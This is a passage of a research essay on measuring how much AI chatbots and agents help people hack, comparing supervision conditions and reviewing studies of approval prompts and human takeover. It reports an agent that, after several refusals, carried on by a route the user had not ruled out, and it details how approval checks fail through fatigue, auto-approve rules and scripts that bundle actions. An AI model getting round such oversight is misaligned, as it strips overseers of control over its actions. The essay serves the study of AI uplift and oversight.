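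Tang and colleagues put the share of users rejecting a suggested command at under 1%, but the figure depends on the denominator. Their counts of more than 20 rejections and about 520 instances of suggested commands or code would make it at least 4%. The logs also omit users who ignored a command without saying so. Even so, open disagreement was rare, and the nominally chat-only condition often resembled an agent whose commands were relayed by a human.

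Lower-scoring teams gave the AI larger tasks as the competition went on. Higher-scoring teams started by giving it whole challenges, perhaps to collect the easy points, and later broke the work into smaller pieces. They also supplied more context, such as an observation that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose.

People with more AI expertise succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was clear from the logs, compared with 27% for those with less. Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by asking how many security challenges people had already solved with AI, so the measure includes some experience of security challenges. They partly interpret the gap as evidence that skill with AI can replace skill in hacking, but it may also reflect that experience.

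### Autonomous agents on the same challenges

Tang and colleagues also ran four agents on the competition's challenges, each with the three Claude models, making 12 configurations. Two of the agents were general-purpose assistants, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and a proprietary security agent. The other two came from academic projects on CTFs. The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each configuration solved.

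| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in model use. Participants had access to the same models, so a better model cannot explain why the agent beat almost all of them. Tang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to people's prompts, which were often vague or left out necessary context. An agent writes its own instructions and reads the output directly.

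Second place overstates how well the agents did as a group, because it was the result of the best of 12 configurations. The median configuration solved only three or four challenges. Agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the Claude Code results come from the best of six prompts. The harness caused many of the failures. For example, the academic agents' tools couldn't hold an interactive session with a website, so these agents solved neither web challenge with any model.

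The developers of the proprietary agent then reran it on the five challenges it had failed, this time watching and stepping in. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 and put the agent ahead of every human team. In one case, the agent had used up its whole budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine without a display. A person told it to examine the program's code instead and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked. Since the agent also got another try, some of the gain might have occurred without help.

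### Is chat-only uplift a lower bound?

If agents can do this well, a chat-only trial might seem to give at least a minimum figure for how much AI helps. The argument needs four premises:

1. Anyone who can use an agent can also ask an AI for advice, so agents add an option and remove none.
2. People with more options do at least as well, because they can ignore the ones that don't help.
3. The trial did not overestimate the effect of chat-only advice.
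4. People outside the trial have models that are at least as capable, and at least as willing to help, as the models in it.

If all four hold, and the people, the tasks and the alternative to AI are similar to those in the trial, AI access helps people at least as much as the trial found.

The first premise is true of most people who use AI, but not of the arms in a trial. Under per-action approval, participants can't act on the target themselves, and in an unsupervised run they can't do anything after launch. Suppose 20% of people finish a task without AI and 30% with a chatbot, while a weak agent finishes it alone 5% of the time. Uplift is then +10 percentage points for chat and −15 for the unsupervised run. Chat-only uplift is a lower bound on the uplift from the best available condition, because chat is one of the candidates, but not on the uplift from every other condition.

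People also don't always choose the best option, which weakens the second premise. In the CTF study, some low-scoring teams repeatedly pasted in the same challenge, hoping for a better answer, which Tang and colleagues compare to playing a slot machine. An agent could encourage the same habit on a larger scale. But a good agent requires less judgement from its user. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% when agents could process 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) instead of 10 million. The operator needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement, whereas a chat participant who wants ten times as many steps has to carry out each one.

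RAND's own results weaken the third premise. An estimate can exceed the true effect by chance, so a cautious minimum would be the bottom of the confidence interval. That interval normally includes zero when an uplift estimate is not statistically significant, as is the case for most of RAND's completion results. For those results, the trial cannot establish a minimum above zero, even though some of the estimates are positive.

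The fourth premise usually holds for capability, since models improve. Their willingness to help is less predictable. A developer may tighten its filters after a trial, and a newer, more capable chatbot might then give an attacker less help than the older one. The premise is more likely to hold for people who have a capable model without such filters.

The comparisons so far make it hard to tell how much more agents add than chatbots. RAND's later retest with a coding agent also used newer models. Tang and colleagues kept the models the same but compared agents with self-selected people in teams. Both results suggest that a capable agent with a good harness adds more than a chatbot, but neither supports that conclusion for a weak agent.

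Even where the argument works, it supports only a decision to act on large uplift in a chat-only trial without waiting for a trial of agents. A developer that finds little uplift has learned very little about agents, because the chat-only result is a minimum for the uplift they could give, not a maximum. For example, almost nobody finished RAND's harder chains with a chatbot, but less than six months after the trial ended, RAND had published the retest in which an agent finished them all.

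### Could a chatbot teach more than an agent?

In the lower-bound argument, the outcome is performance with AI. Someone might instead care what people can do on their own afterwards. A chat participant has to run the commands, read the errors and describe the problem, and may learn something from each, while a person who watches an agent finish the job may learn nothing. If so, chat could produce more uplift than an agent on a later test without AI, and the lower bound would not hold for that outcome.

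Studies of learning in fields other than security give the objection some support. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could request AI help. Those who requested help performed worse once it was gone, and those who put in more independent effort gained more skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews experiments whose overall results are mixed, but in which learning repeatedly varied with how people used the AI. In one, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while people who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains. In another, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower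 on a quiz, and the losses were associated with delegating the work.

In nearly all of these comparisons, people chose whether to ask for explanations or answers. Those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

The chat-only condition doesn't control how people use AI. In the CTF study, one participant with no experience in any of the subjects kept asking questions, applied the answers to new tasks and finished with the second-highest score in that group. Many other participants delegated whole challenges to the same assistant. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) calls it "strategic passivity" when newcomers defer to the AI instead of forming their own analysis, which they can do as easily in a chat window as with an agent.

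People may also learn from working with agents. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) follows one computer science student, new to hacking, who worked on CTF challenges with an agentic framework for almost a year. The framework gave her an overview of the field and some structure for her work, though the study also raises concerns about dependency. The student was one of the paper's two authors, and nobody did the same challenges with a chatbot for comparison.

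A trial could settle the matter by giving every arm a second session without AI. Suppose, again with invented figures, that completion in the first session is 20% for the control arm, 30% with a chatbot and 60% with an agent. In the second session, a week later, the same arms reach 25%, 35% and 22%. The chatbot's uplift would be 10 points both times, while the agent's would fall from 40 points to −3. The chatbot's uplift would then be a lower bound on the agent's only in the first session, and participants would have learned more from using the chatbot.

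## Agents that need approval for each action

An agent that needs approval for each action does the typing that a chatbot leaves to participants, but it can't interact with the target without their consent. Their workload depends mainly on what counts as one action.

### The unit of approval

An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to the harness to use a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. One call can contain several commands, and a harness can group calls into a batch or ask once for approval of a whole plan. The table gives illustrative numbers for an agent that needs 200 commands to retrieve the file from the inner server of the two-machine range.

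| Unit | What the participant approves | Decisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Command | One instruction to one machine | 200 |
| Tool call | One request, containing two commands on average | 100 |
| Batch | Ten commands shown together | 20 |
| Plan | A description of the steps, before the agent starts | 1 |

In the per-action condition, participants can approve either individual commands or individual tool calls. If they approve commands in a batch, they see the real commands but can't react to the result of one before the next one runs. If they approve a plan, they are approving a description that the agent may depart from. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. A trial that lets the agent run freely after participants approve its plan is closer to goal-level direction.

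The tool call is the easiest unit of approval to enforce, because the harness already handles each call separately. But the model decides how much to put into each call, so one model could make 60 approval requests for the same work that takes another model 200. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that can replace human approval in the company's coding agent. The check treats a chain of joined commands as one action and evaluates a script by its contents.

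Scripts are the hardest case. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Approving a script that performs fifty steps counts as one approval, because the participant made one decision. Whether it also counts as one action depends on what the script does. A script that runs the same check on fifty addresses is equivalent to a single scanning command, and a participant can sensibly judge it as a whole. But if a script enters the inner server and its next step depends on what it finds there, the participant has approved a batch of actions, some of which depend on results nobody has seen yet. Without the script, the agent would have had to ask for approval at those points.

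Researchers testing per-action approval should therefore show the approver the contents of every script and instruct the agent to split up any script that makes such choices. If they allow these scripts anyway, "batch approval" is a more accurate name for the arm. In both cases they should record the number of actions per approval, because 40 approvals could cover 40 actions or 2,000.

### What the participant sees and can answer

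An approval request may show only the command, or also explain what it does. A novice who sees only the command can do little except trust it. An explanation gives them something to judge, but it also teaches them about the attack, much as a chatbot would. The same model that chose the command usually writes the explanation, so the explanation may contain the same mistake, stated confidently.

Researchers also have to decide which actions need approval. In its manual-approval mode, Claude Code requires approval to run commands or modify files, but not to read files. This suits programmers, since reading a file doesn't damage it. In the range, however, the goal of the attack is to read the file on the inner server, so a hacking trial should require approval for everything the agent does to the target, including reading.

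Letting participants edit the agent's proposals changes the condition substantially, because a skilled participant in a hacking trial could then write every command and use the agent only to run them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports an experiment with an AI assistant for everyday tasks such as booking flights. Participants who oversaw each step could let it proceed, give written feedback or specify the action themselves. They specified an action 445 times and gave feedback before an action only 91 times. The strict version of the condition lets participants approve or refuse a command and give a reason for refusing, but not rewrite it. The reason matters because it is the only way for the participant's knowledge to reach the agent during the run, and a refusal alone doesn't identify what was wrong.

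A refusal can also be ambiguous. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee had refused several requests when the agent stopped asking and carried on, apparently by a route the interviewee had not ruled out. The researchers recommend separating the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. In the range, refusing a command that restarts a service might mean "try another command" or "leave that service alone", and a single button doesn't let the person specify which.

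Some agents will keep proposing variations of what the participant has just refused, so the harness needs a limit on repeated refusals. Anthropic's automated check passes the decision to a human after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In an approval arm, the agent would similarly stop and ask the participant for guidance, which gives the participant a larger role than refusing does.

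If the participant doesn't answer, the agent can wait, treat the silence as a refusal or go ahead. Going ahead would violate the approval requirement, since the participant would have only a veto, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Treating silence as a refusal could make the agent abandon a good route because the participant was briefly away. Waiting takes more time but ensures that the participant approves each action.

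An "always allow" button weakens this condition the most, because after one click every later action of that type runs without the participant's approval. If the type is broad enough, the participant is in effect no longer in the approval arm. Many people use this option. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. The share who allowed any shell command was 5%, and another 43% allowed everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. About 62% had switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

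Researchers should remove the auto-approve button if they want to measure per-action approval. They should keep it if they want to measure how people use a commercial product, but the trial then tests a mixture of supervision conditions chosen by each participant.

### How closely people look

Most of the evidence comes from programming. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%, so the refusal rate may have more than halved, although the users and prompts may also have changed. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

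These figures don't measure how many of the approvals were mistakes, but Anthropic also ran an experiment that gives some idea. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to requests as they see more of them.

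Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to support making the automated check the default on most of its plans, so it had a commercial interest in showing that human approval works badly. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to protect. The decline over a session is harder to interpret than the overall figure because Anthropic doesn't say in the article whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may be overrepresented among the testers who saw that many prompts, which could explain some of the decline.

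A bigger difficulty for hacking trials is that the testers had to notice a different kind of error. They were looking at a command that would harm the computer's owner, while a participant attacking a range mostly needs to notice that a command won't work or will waste an hour. That takes knowledge of the task more than caution, so the 13.6% figure is weak evidence of how well participants would do it.

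Human approval has worked better in independent experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance. The 34 people who decided whether to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

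The 34 participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. The session was short, the requests were in plain language, and more than a third of the requests deserved refusal. Even so, their judgement varied with the request. Thirty approved an unrequested call to the airport, while only seven approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

Another group in Yan's experiment could set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but the smaller number did not make them more careful. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity, and had explicitly approved most of what got through. Of their 140 rules, 114 were to ask each time. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is a little weaker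 than a fully randomized one.

People seem to examine requests more carefully when they are rare. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had 22 people watch recordings of an agent using websites with manipulative designs. The participants almost always examined explicit requests for confirmation, such as before placing an order. They avoided the manipulation more often than people doing the tasks themselves on ten of the sixteen websites, and less often on two. But they concentrated on the agent's chosen path and missed things elsewhere on the page. In a hacking trial, participants with the same habit might judge each proposed command reasonably well without noticing an easier way to break in.

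Surveys suggest that people vary a lot in how carefully they review an agent's requests. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, 33.6% skimming them and 20.6% approving by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that approvals defeat the purpose of a fast agent "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". These answers are self-reported and probably overstate how careful people are.

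Participants in a range may be even less careful. In the same survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A range is such an environment, and nothing a participant approves there can damage their own computer or get them arrested.

### What approval adds to an attack

If an agent makes 200 proposals and the participant spends 10 seconds on each, reviewing them would add about 33 minutes. That pace is close to the one in Yan's experiment, where 18 decisions took 142 seconds, or about 8 seconds each. At a refusal rate of 3%, the participant would refuse six proposals, and each refusal would have to save about five and a half minutes on average to make up for the lost time.

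A delay of 33 minutes is 7% of an eight-hour session and would seldom determine whether someone finishes, but it is more than half of a one-hour session. The illustration also assumes that the participant answers immediately. The real delay could be much longer, because the agent has to wait whenever the participant is reading something else or taking a break.

The most obvious benefit of approval is that it can catch errors before they happen. This benefit depends on how far an error would spread. In *When Should Users Check?* by Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), 48 people had to find and repair mistakes made by agents they supervised. Checking at intermediate points instead of only at the end shortened the average task by 13.5%. The intermediate checks saved about 29% when the error came early, but made the task 4.5% longer when it came late. Participants checked several steps at a time,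 so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of approving every action, which would have added more interruptions.

An agent can recover from many errors in a hacking task within seconds by reading the error message and trying something else, so a human who stops the command saves almost no time. Approval is more useful against errors that the agent can't undo, such as crashing the only service that leads to the inner server, or doesn't notice, such as searching the wrong machine for an hour. It could also prevent actions that would alert a defender. But in a range like AISI's, which had no penalty for setting off alerts, this caution would not improve the score and might lower it.

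Participants can also contribute something that the agent lacks. In the everyday-assistant experiment, the agent often chose a travel itinerary that didn't match the user's request. It got this task right 6% of the time on its own and 23% of the time when participants oversaw each step. Participants could see the mismatch because they had the request in front of them. Across all six tasks, though, step-by-step oversight didn't improve accuracy, which was 54% without human involvement and 53% with it. The agent used GPT-3.5, a very weak model by current standards, which ought to have left plenty of room for human help.

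A hacking novice is unlikely to know anything useful that a current model doesn't. An expert might, for instance from having seen a similar network, but can tell the agent only if the interface lets them give a reason when they refuse an action.

Refusals can also be wrong. Yan's participants blocked about 6% of the necessary actions. If an attack had 11 necessary steps and people had an independent 6% chance of refusing each one, only about half of them would approve every step at the first attempt. The agent could propose a refused step again, but it might rule out that approach instead.

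A participant who approves every action adds only delay. Lovelace et al. (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, deliberately created a similar condition when they tested an older version of PentestGPT, a security testing tool. A person ran every command the system proposed and returned the full output, but didn't choose actions, correct the model or change its plan. This differs from per-action approval because the person typed the commands, but it shows how a human can take part in every step of an attack without influencing it.

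### Could a trial drop this condition?

Every arm needs participants, so researchers have good reason to leave out one whose result they can predict. The argument for leaving out per-action approval is that people approve almost every proposal without much thought. If an agent's proposals are always approved, it does the same things as an agent that never asks. The approval arm would therefore produce the same result more slowly, and its participants would be more useful in other arms.

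A 3% refusal rate applies to each proposed action, and a long attack has many of them. If refusals were independent, 99.8% of runs with 200 proposals would include at least one refusal. A single refusal can send the agent down a different route, after which the run may have little in common with one that didn't need approval. However, refusals probably cluster among a few careful people, so more runs would have none.

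A high approval rate also doesn't show that people aren't thinking, because most proposals may deserve approval. If 98% of an agent's commands are sensible, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them, and so does a careless one who refuses 2% at random. In Yan's experiment, people approved about 73% of all requests, and the rate was that low mainly because so many of the requests were bad. Researchers can tell careful reviewers from careless ones only if they know which proposals are faulty. Anthropic's testers do provide evidence of carelessness, but for commands that endanger the user. None of the experiments described here included a deliberately faulty proposal in a hacking task.

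Experts may also review better than novices. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the visible checks didn't catch. Beginners resolved 16.7% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the percentages are imprecise, but the direction is plausible.

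This advantage may not carry over to an approval arm. Participants in that experiment reviewed finished code at their own pace, and spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect, compared with 5.8 where they didn't. Participants who have to approve 200 commands are unlikely to spend ten minutes on each. People who review code carefully also may not review actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved some type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which is not reliably different.

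Developers who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without careful review. In the campus CTF, participants' trust in the AI's output fell after they had used it, especially among those who knew more about the subject. Tang and colleagues studied a chatbot, so they couldn't observe approvals, but the more knowledgeable participants would at least have had reasons to refuse some actions.

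The 39% rejection rate for plans is the clearest sign that people will use a right to refuse. A plan gives them one substantial thing to read, at a point when changing course is easy. However, people often reject a plan as part of working out what they want, and a high rejection rate doesn't prove that the rejections improve the result. In the everyday-assistant experiment, editing a faulty plan raised the success rate on one task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But editing a correct plan for setting an alarm lowered success from 95% to 75% when the agent then executed the edited plan automatically. Overall, plan editing produced no reliable improvement. These results are a reason to test plan approval as a separate condition, but they don't strengthen the case for approving single commands.

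The argument for dropping per-action approval is fairly strong for a trial in which novices use a capable agent over a long session. They would probably approve most actions without evaluating them, and the difference from goal-level direction would be small and hard to detect. The argument is much weaker for experts, who may know which actions to refuse and be confident enough to refuse them.

A pilot could show with little effort whether novices and experts in a particular trial can tell faulty proposals from sound ones. Researchers would insert a few proposals they know are faulty and compare how often each group refuses them with how often it refuses sound ones. If neither group can tell the two apart, the approval arm would measure little besides delay. The planted errors should stay out of the main trial, because noticing one may make participants more suspicious of later proposals.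 Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants resolved 50% of hidden defects when the task came immediately after a visible failure, but only 9% when a correct task came in between.

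## Goal-level direction with human takeover

Under goal-level direction, the participant states an objective, and the agent plans the work and carries it out without asking for permission. The participant can message the agent, pause it, change its objective or take over the keyboard. This condition covers both someone who types one sentence and watches for an hour and someone who steps in every five minutes.

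Without approval prompts, participants have to notice for themselves when the agent needs help, perhaps while its log scrolls past faster than they can read.

### Asking, interrupting and taking over

During a run, a person can respond when the agent asks for help, interrupt the agent, or perform a step themselves. These actions require different skills, so readers can learn little about what participants could do from a single count of "interventions".

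When the agent asks for help, it has already noticed the problem, so the participant only needs to know the answer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists common reasons why Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 turns, where a turn is the work it does between a user's message and its next stop. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, needed diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and needed credentials or access in 12%. Choosing between two routes to the inner server might take security skill, but giving the agent a password does not.

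Even when participants make the decisions, they may be adopting the agent's preferences. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomized trial in which 50 experienced analysts studied data with a coding agent. For several judgement calls, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, participants followed the agent's preference 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance, yet more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A hacking novice who answers every question from the agent could likewise be following its preferences.

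In the strict version of the condition, the agent doesn't ask participants questions, because these would alert those who had stopped paying attention. Some models will end a turn with a question anyway, and the harness can then send a fixed reply telling the agent to use its own judgement. Researchers who let participants answer instead should describe this as a variant of the condition.

To interrupt usefully, the participant has to notice trouble without being told. Writing "You have been searching the same machine for twenty minutes, try something else" takes attention but hardly any knowledge of hacking, while naming a better route takes both. In Anthropic's sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. The content of an interruption is therefore better evidence of the participant's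 skill than the interruption itself.

Of the three, only a takeover can show hands-on hacking ability, though it often doesn't. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* that people stepped in when an agent got caught in a loop, ignored a preference, or couldn't handle a drop-down menu or a captcha. A participant who solves a captcha for the agent has taken over without showing any knowledge of security.

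Takeovers also need rules for work in progress. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) notes that an interrupted agent might abort at once or finish its current step, and that recent actions may need undoing. If the agent's last command is still running on the outer machine when the participant starts typing, the two can interfere with each other. When the agent resumes, it needs a record of what the participant did, or it may repeat or undo that work.

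### Measuring how much people take over

Huq and colleagues recorded 20 people who each completed 20 web tasks with an agent, such as finding a flight within a budget. On the ten tasks that everyone shared, the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the human 1.6. The researchers described each person's behaviour with four measures, which also suit a hacking trial:

- Frequency is the number of takeovers divided by all steps in the run.
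- Intensity is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps.
- Position is how far through the run the human steps occur, on average.
- The handback rate is the share of takeovers after which the agent acts again.

Suppose a run on the two-machine range has 180 agent steps and 20 human steps over four takeovers, and the agent resumes after three of them. The takeover frequency is 4/200, or 2%, the intensity is 20/180, or 11%, and the handback rate is 75%. A takeover begins when the human acts, so none of these measures reflects the involvement of a participant who only sends messages. A hacking trial should count messages separately.

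The measures separated people whom a simple count of interventions would have grouped together. Some users rarely stepped in, and when they did, they stepped in late and finished the task themselves. Others stepped in early, fixed one thing and gave control back. A third group hardly ever intervened, and a fourth alternated with the agent throughout. The researchers set their clustering method to find four groups among only 20 people, so the exact number of styles means little. The tasks also averaged fewer than ten steps, whereas an intrusion may need hundreds.

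### How specific can a goal be?

Participants under goal-level direction can write instructions that leave the agent anything from the whole problem to a single keystroke. The table grades example instructions for the two-machine range.

| Grade | Example instruction | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overall objective | "Find the flag on this network." | Everything, including that an inner server exists |
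| 2. Named target | "Retrieve the file from the inner server." | How to reach the server and find the file |
| 3. Outline plan | "Survey the outer machine, use it to reach the inner server, then retrieve the file." | How to complete each stage and when to move on |
| 4. Single stage | "Find out which other machines the outer machine can reach, then stop." | How to complete this stage |
| 5. Exact action | "Run the command I have written below and show me the output." | Nothing |

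An instruction is a goal if it describes a result and leaves the agent to choose the actions. Grades 1 to 4 meet this test, but grade 4 barely does, because a participant who gives one stage at a time does all the long-term planning. Grade 5 fails it because the participant chooses the actions and the agent only carries them out.

Researchers should keep participants who write grade 5 instructions, for the same reason they should keep chatbot users who paste commands without reading them. But if most instructions in the arm are grade 5, the trial provides little evidence about agents that pursue goals.

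Specific instructions can also give away part of the solution. Grade 2 reveals that there is an inner server, which someone with a chatbot might take an hour to discover. If the researchers supply the first instruction, participants in every other arm need the same information. If participants write it themselves, an expert can put a lot of knowledge into it. This knowledge would help an unsupervised agent just as much, so it can't explain a difference between an unsupervised run and one with goal-level direction, as long as participants write equally good first instructions in both.

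Vague instructions may be enough for a capable agent. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a real attacker who often gave Claude only vague prompts and let it work out the rest.

### Restarting a stuck process

Sometimes an agent starts a command that never finishes, and waits for it. A person who knows nothing about hacking can notice this, stop the command, and tell the agent to continue. Whether this counts as supervision depends on who or what decides that the command is stuck.

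An unsupervised run can include automatic restarts, in which the harness stops any command that has produced no output for ten minutes. But a person who looks at the screen and decides that a command is stuck rather than slow has supervised the run, even if only for a few seconds. That person can also be wrong. For example, a novice might kill a slow search of the network just before it finds the inner server.

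These few seconds can greatly affect the results. Suppose each of an agent's 200 commands has a 1% chance of hanging forever, independently of the others. About 87% of runs (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) would then hang at least once. With no timer and no human, nearly all of those runs would fail, and researchers would credit human supervision with an improvement that a timer could have provided. They should therefore use the same timer in every agent arm.

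### The expert who does most of the work

An expert might let the agent survey the outer machine for half an hour, then take the keyboard and work alone for the remaining seven and a half hours. That expert is still in the goal-level condition, because the set-up allowed the takeover. Excluding such experts would bias the result, since many of them will have taken over because their agent was doing badly.

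Their results still show what happens when experts have access to an agent, but not how well agents work under direction. If human steps outnumber agent steps in most runs, researchers should report this next to the uplift estimate. A limit on takeovers would keep the agent working but would also change the treatment, and the expert might reach the limit just when the agent most needs help.

### RAND's retest with a coding agent

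After its randomized trial of chatbots, RAND ran the same challenges again using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen and colleagues report that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour and that model use cost less than $20 in total. The prompts were straightforward and contained no meaningful security knowledge. Human oversight was minimal and was used to work around hung processes.

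This is a minimal form of goal-level direction. A person dealt with the hung processes, so the run wasn't unsupervised, but nobody reviewed the agent's commands one by one, as per-action approval would require.

The difference from the earlier trial by Aguirre and colleagues is too large to be due to chance, but RAND has results for only two of the four combinations needed to explain it.

| | 2025 models | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
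|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | RAND's trial: almost nobody finished the harder chains in eight hours | No result from RAND |
| Coding agent | No result from RAND | RAND's retest: the agent solved each challenge in under an hour |

The newer models and the agent tools probably both contributed to the change. The models would explain most of it if they had also made chatbot users fast, while the tools would if the 2025 models had done nearly as well in an agent harness. Tang and colleagues found that agents with 2025 models could outscore most human teams on other challenges, so the harness may well account for a good part of the difference.

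The operators also changed. The trial's participants were new to the challenges, while the researchers who did the retest had already run a trial on them. The researchers kept security knowledge out of the prompts, but they knew that each challenge had a solution, and they may have been better than a novice at telling a hung process from a slow one. Nobody randomly assigned people to the chatbot or the agent. The retest also had no arm with more supervision or with none, so the contribution of the minimal oversight is unknown.

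Sperisen and colleagues also saw a model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the target. They treat this as a warning about systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an intrusion. It is also a reason to restore the range to its original state before each run of a trial, so that later participants do not benefit from earlier participants' work.

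A pilot by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how to separate one of these changes from the rest. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same training program run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. To isolate the effect of supervision instead of the model, a hacking trial would keep both the model and the task the same and vary what people may do.

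The retest shows that someone with no expertise to put into the prompts can get through these challenges with a widely available agent, and this conclusion doesn't depend on random assignment. But it was a demonstration by a few researchers, so we can't use it to estimate what percentage of novices would succeed or how much a more active supervisor would add.

### How supervision changes with experience

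Anthropic's usage data show how people supervise an agent when nobody assigns them a condition. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

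Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. New users rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action at the prompt. The numbers fit this interpretation well, but alone they don't show that experienced users watch more closely. If experienced users' turns lasted three times as long, for example, interrupting 9% of turns instead of 5% would mean fewer interruptions per hour. They may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually keen and may have supervised agents differently from the start.

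Part of the rise in automatic approval also comes from how the product worked. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so people who preferred to work without prompts first had to find the setting that turned them off.

Most participants in a one-day hacking trial would resemble the new users. They might let a stuck agent continue longer than they would after a month of practice. A training session on an unrelated task would help, but a few hours can't replace the experience gained over hundreds of sessions.

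Anthropic's later study *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. In a hacking trial, the researchers have already decided that the objective is to find the flag and that finding it counts as success, so participants have fewer planning decisions to make than programmers do. Human direction might therefore add less.

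The study also rated each user's expertise at the task. A prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. Sessions ended in verified success, meaning there was evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time for novices and 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. Most of the improvement therefore came between novice and intermediate. A hacking trial that recruited only novices and experts couldn't detect this pattern.

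Expertise was also associated with better recovery. When sessions ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success in 4% of them, compared with 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of troubled sessions without writing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for the other groups.

Anthropic compared sessions with similar work, task value and timing, which removes some alternative explanations. A more serious problem is that Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A user may look more expert because the session went well, so the gap probably overstates what expertise contributes. Nearly all of the evidence also comes from ordinary work with a coding tool, where knowing the subject may help either more or less than it does in an attack.

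### One novice with a security agent

Schachner and Wachter's year-long case study is the closest look at a hacking novice directing an agent. The novice, a student, used CAI, an open-source framework that connects a language model to security tools, on five challenges from Austria's national cybersecurity competition. For comparison, the researchers surveyed 29 people who had tried the competition's challenges, and between four and 18 of them answered for each challenge.

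| Challenge | Respondents who solved it | Their mean time | Student's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed | 89% of 18 | 1.8 hours | 7 hours |
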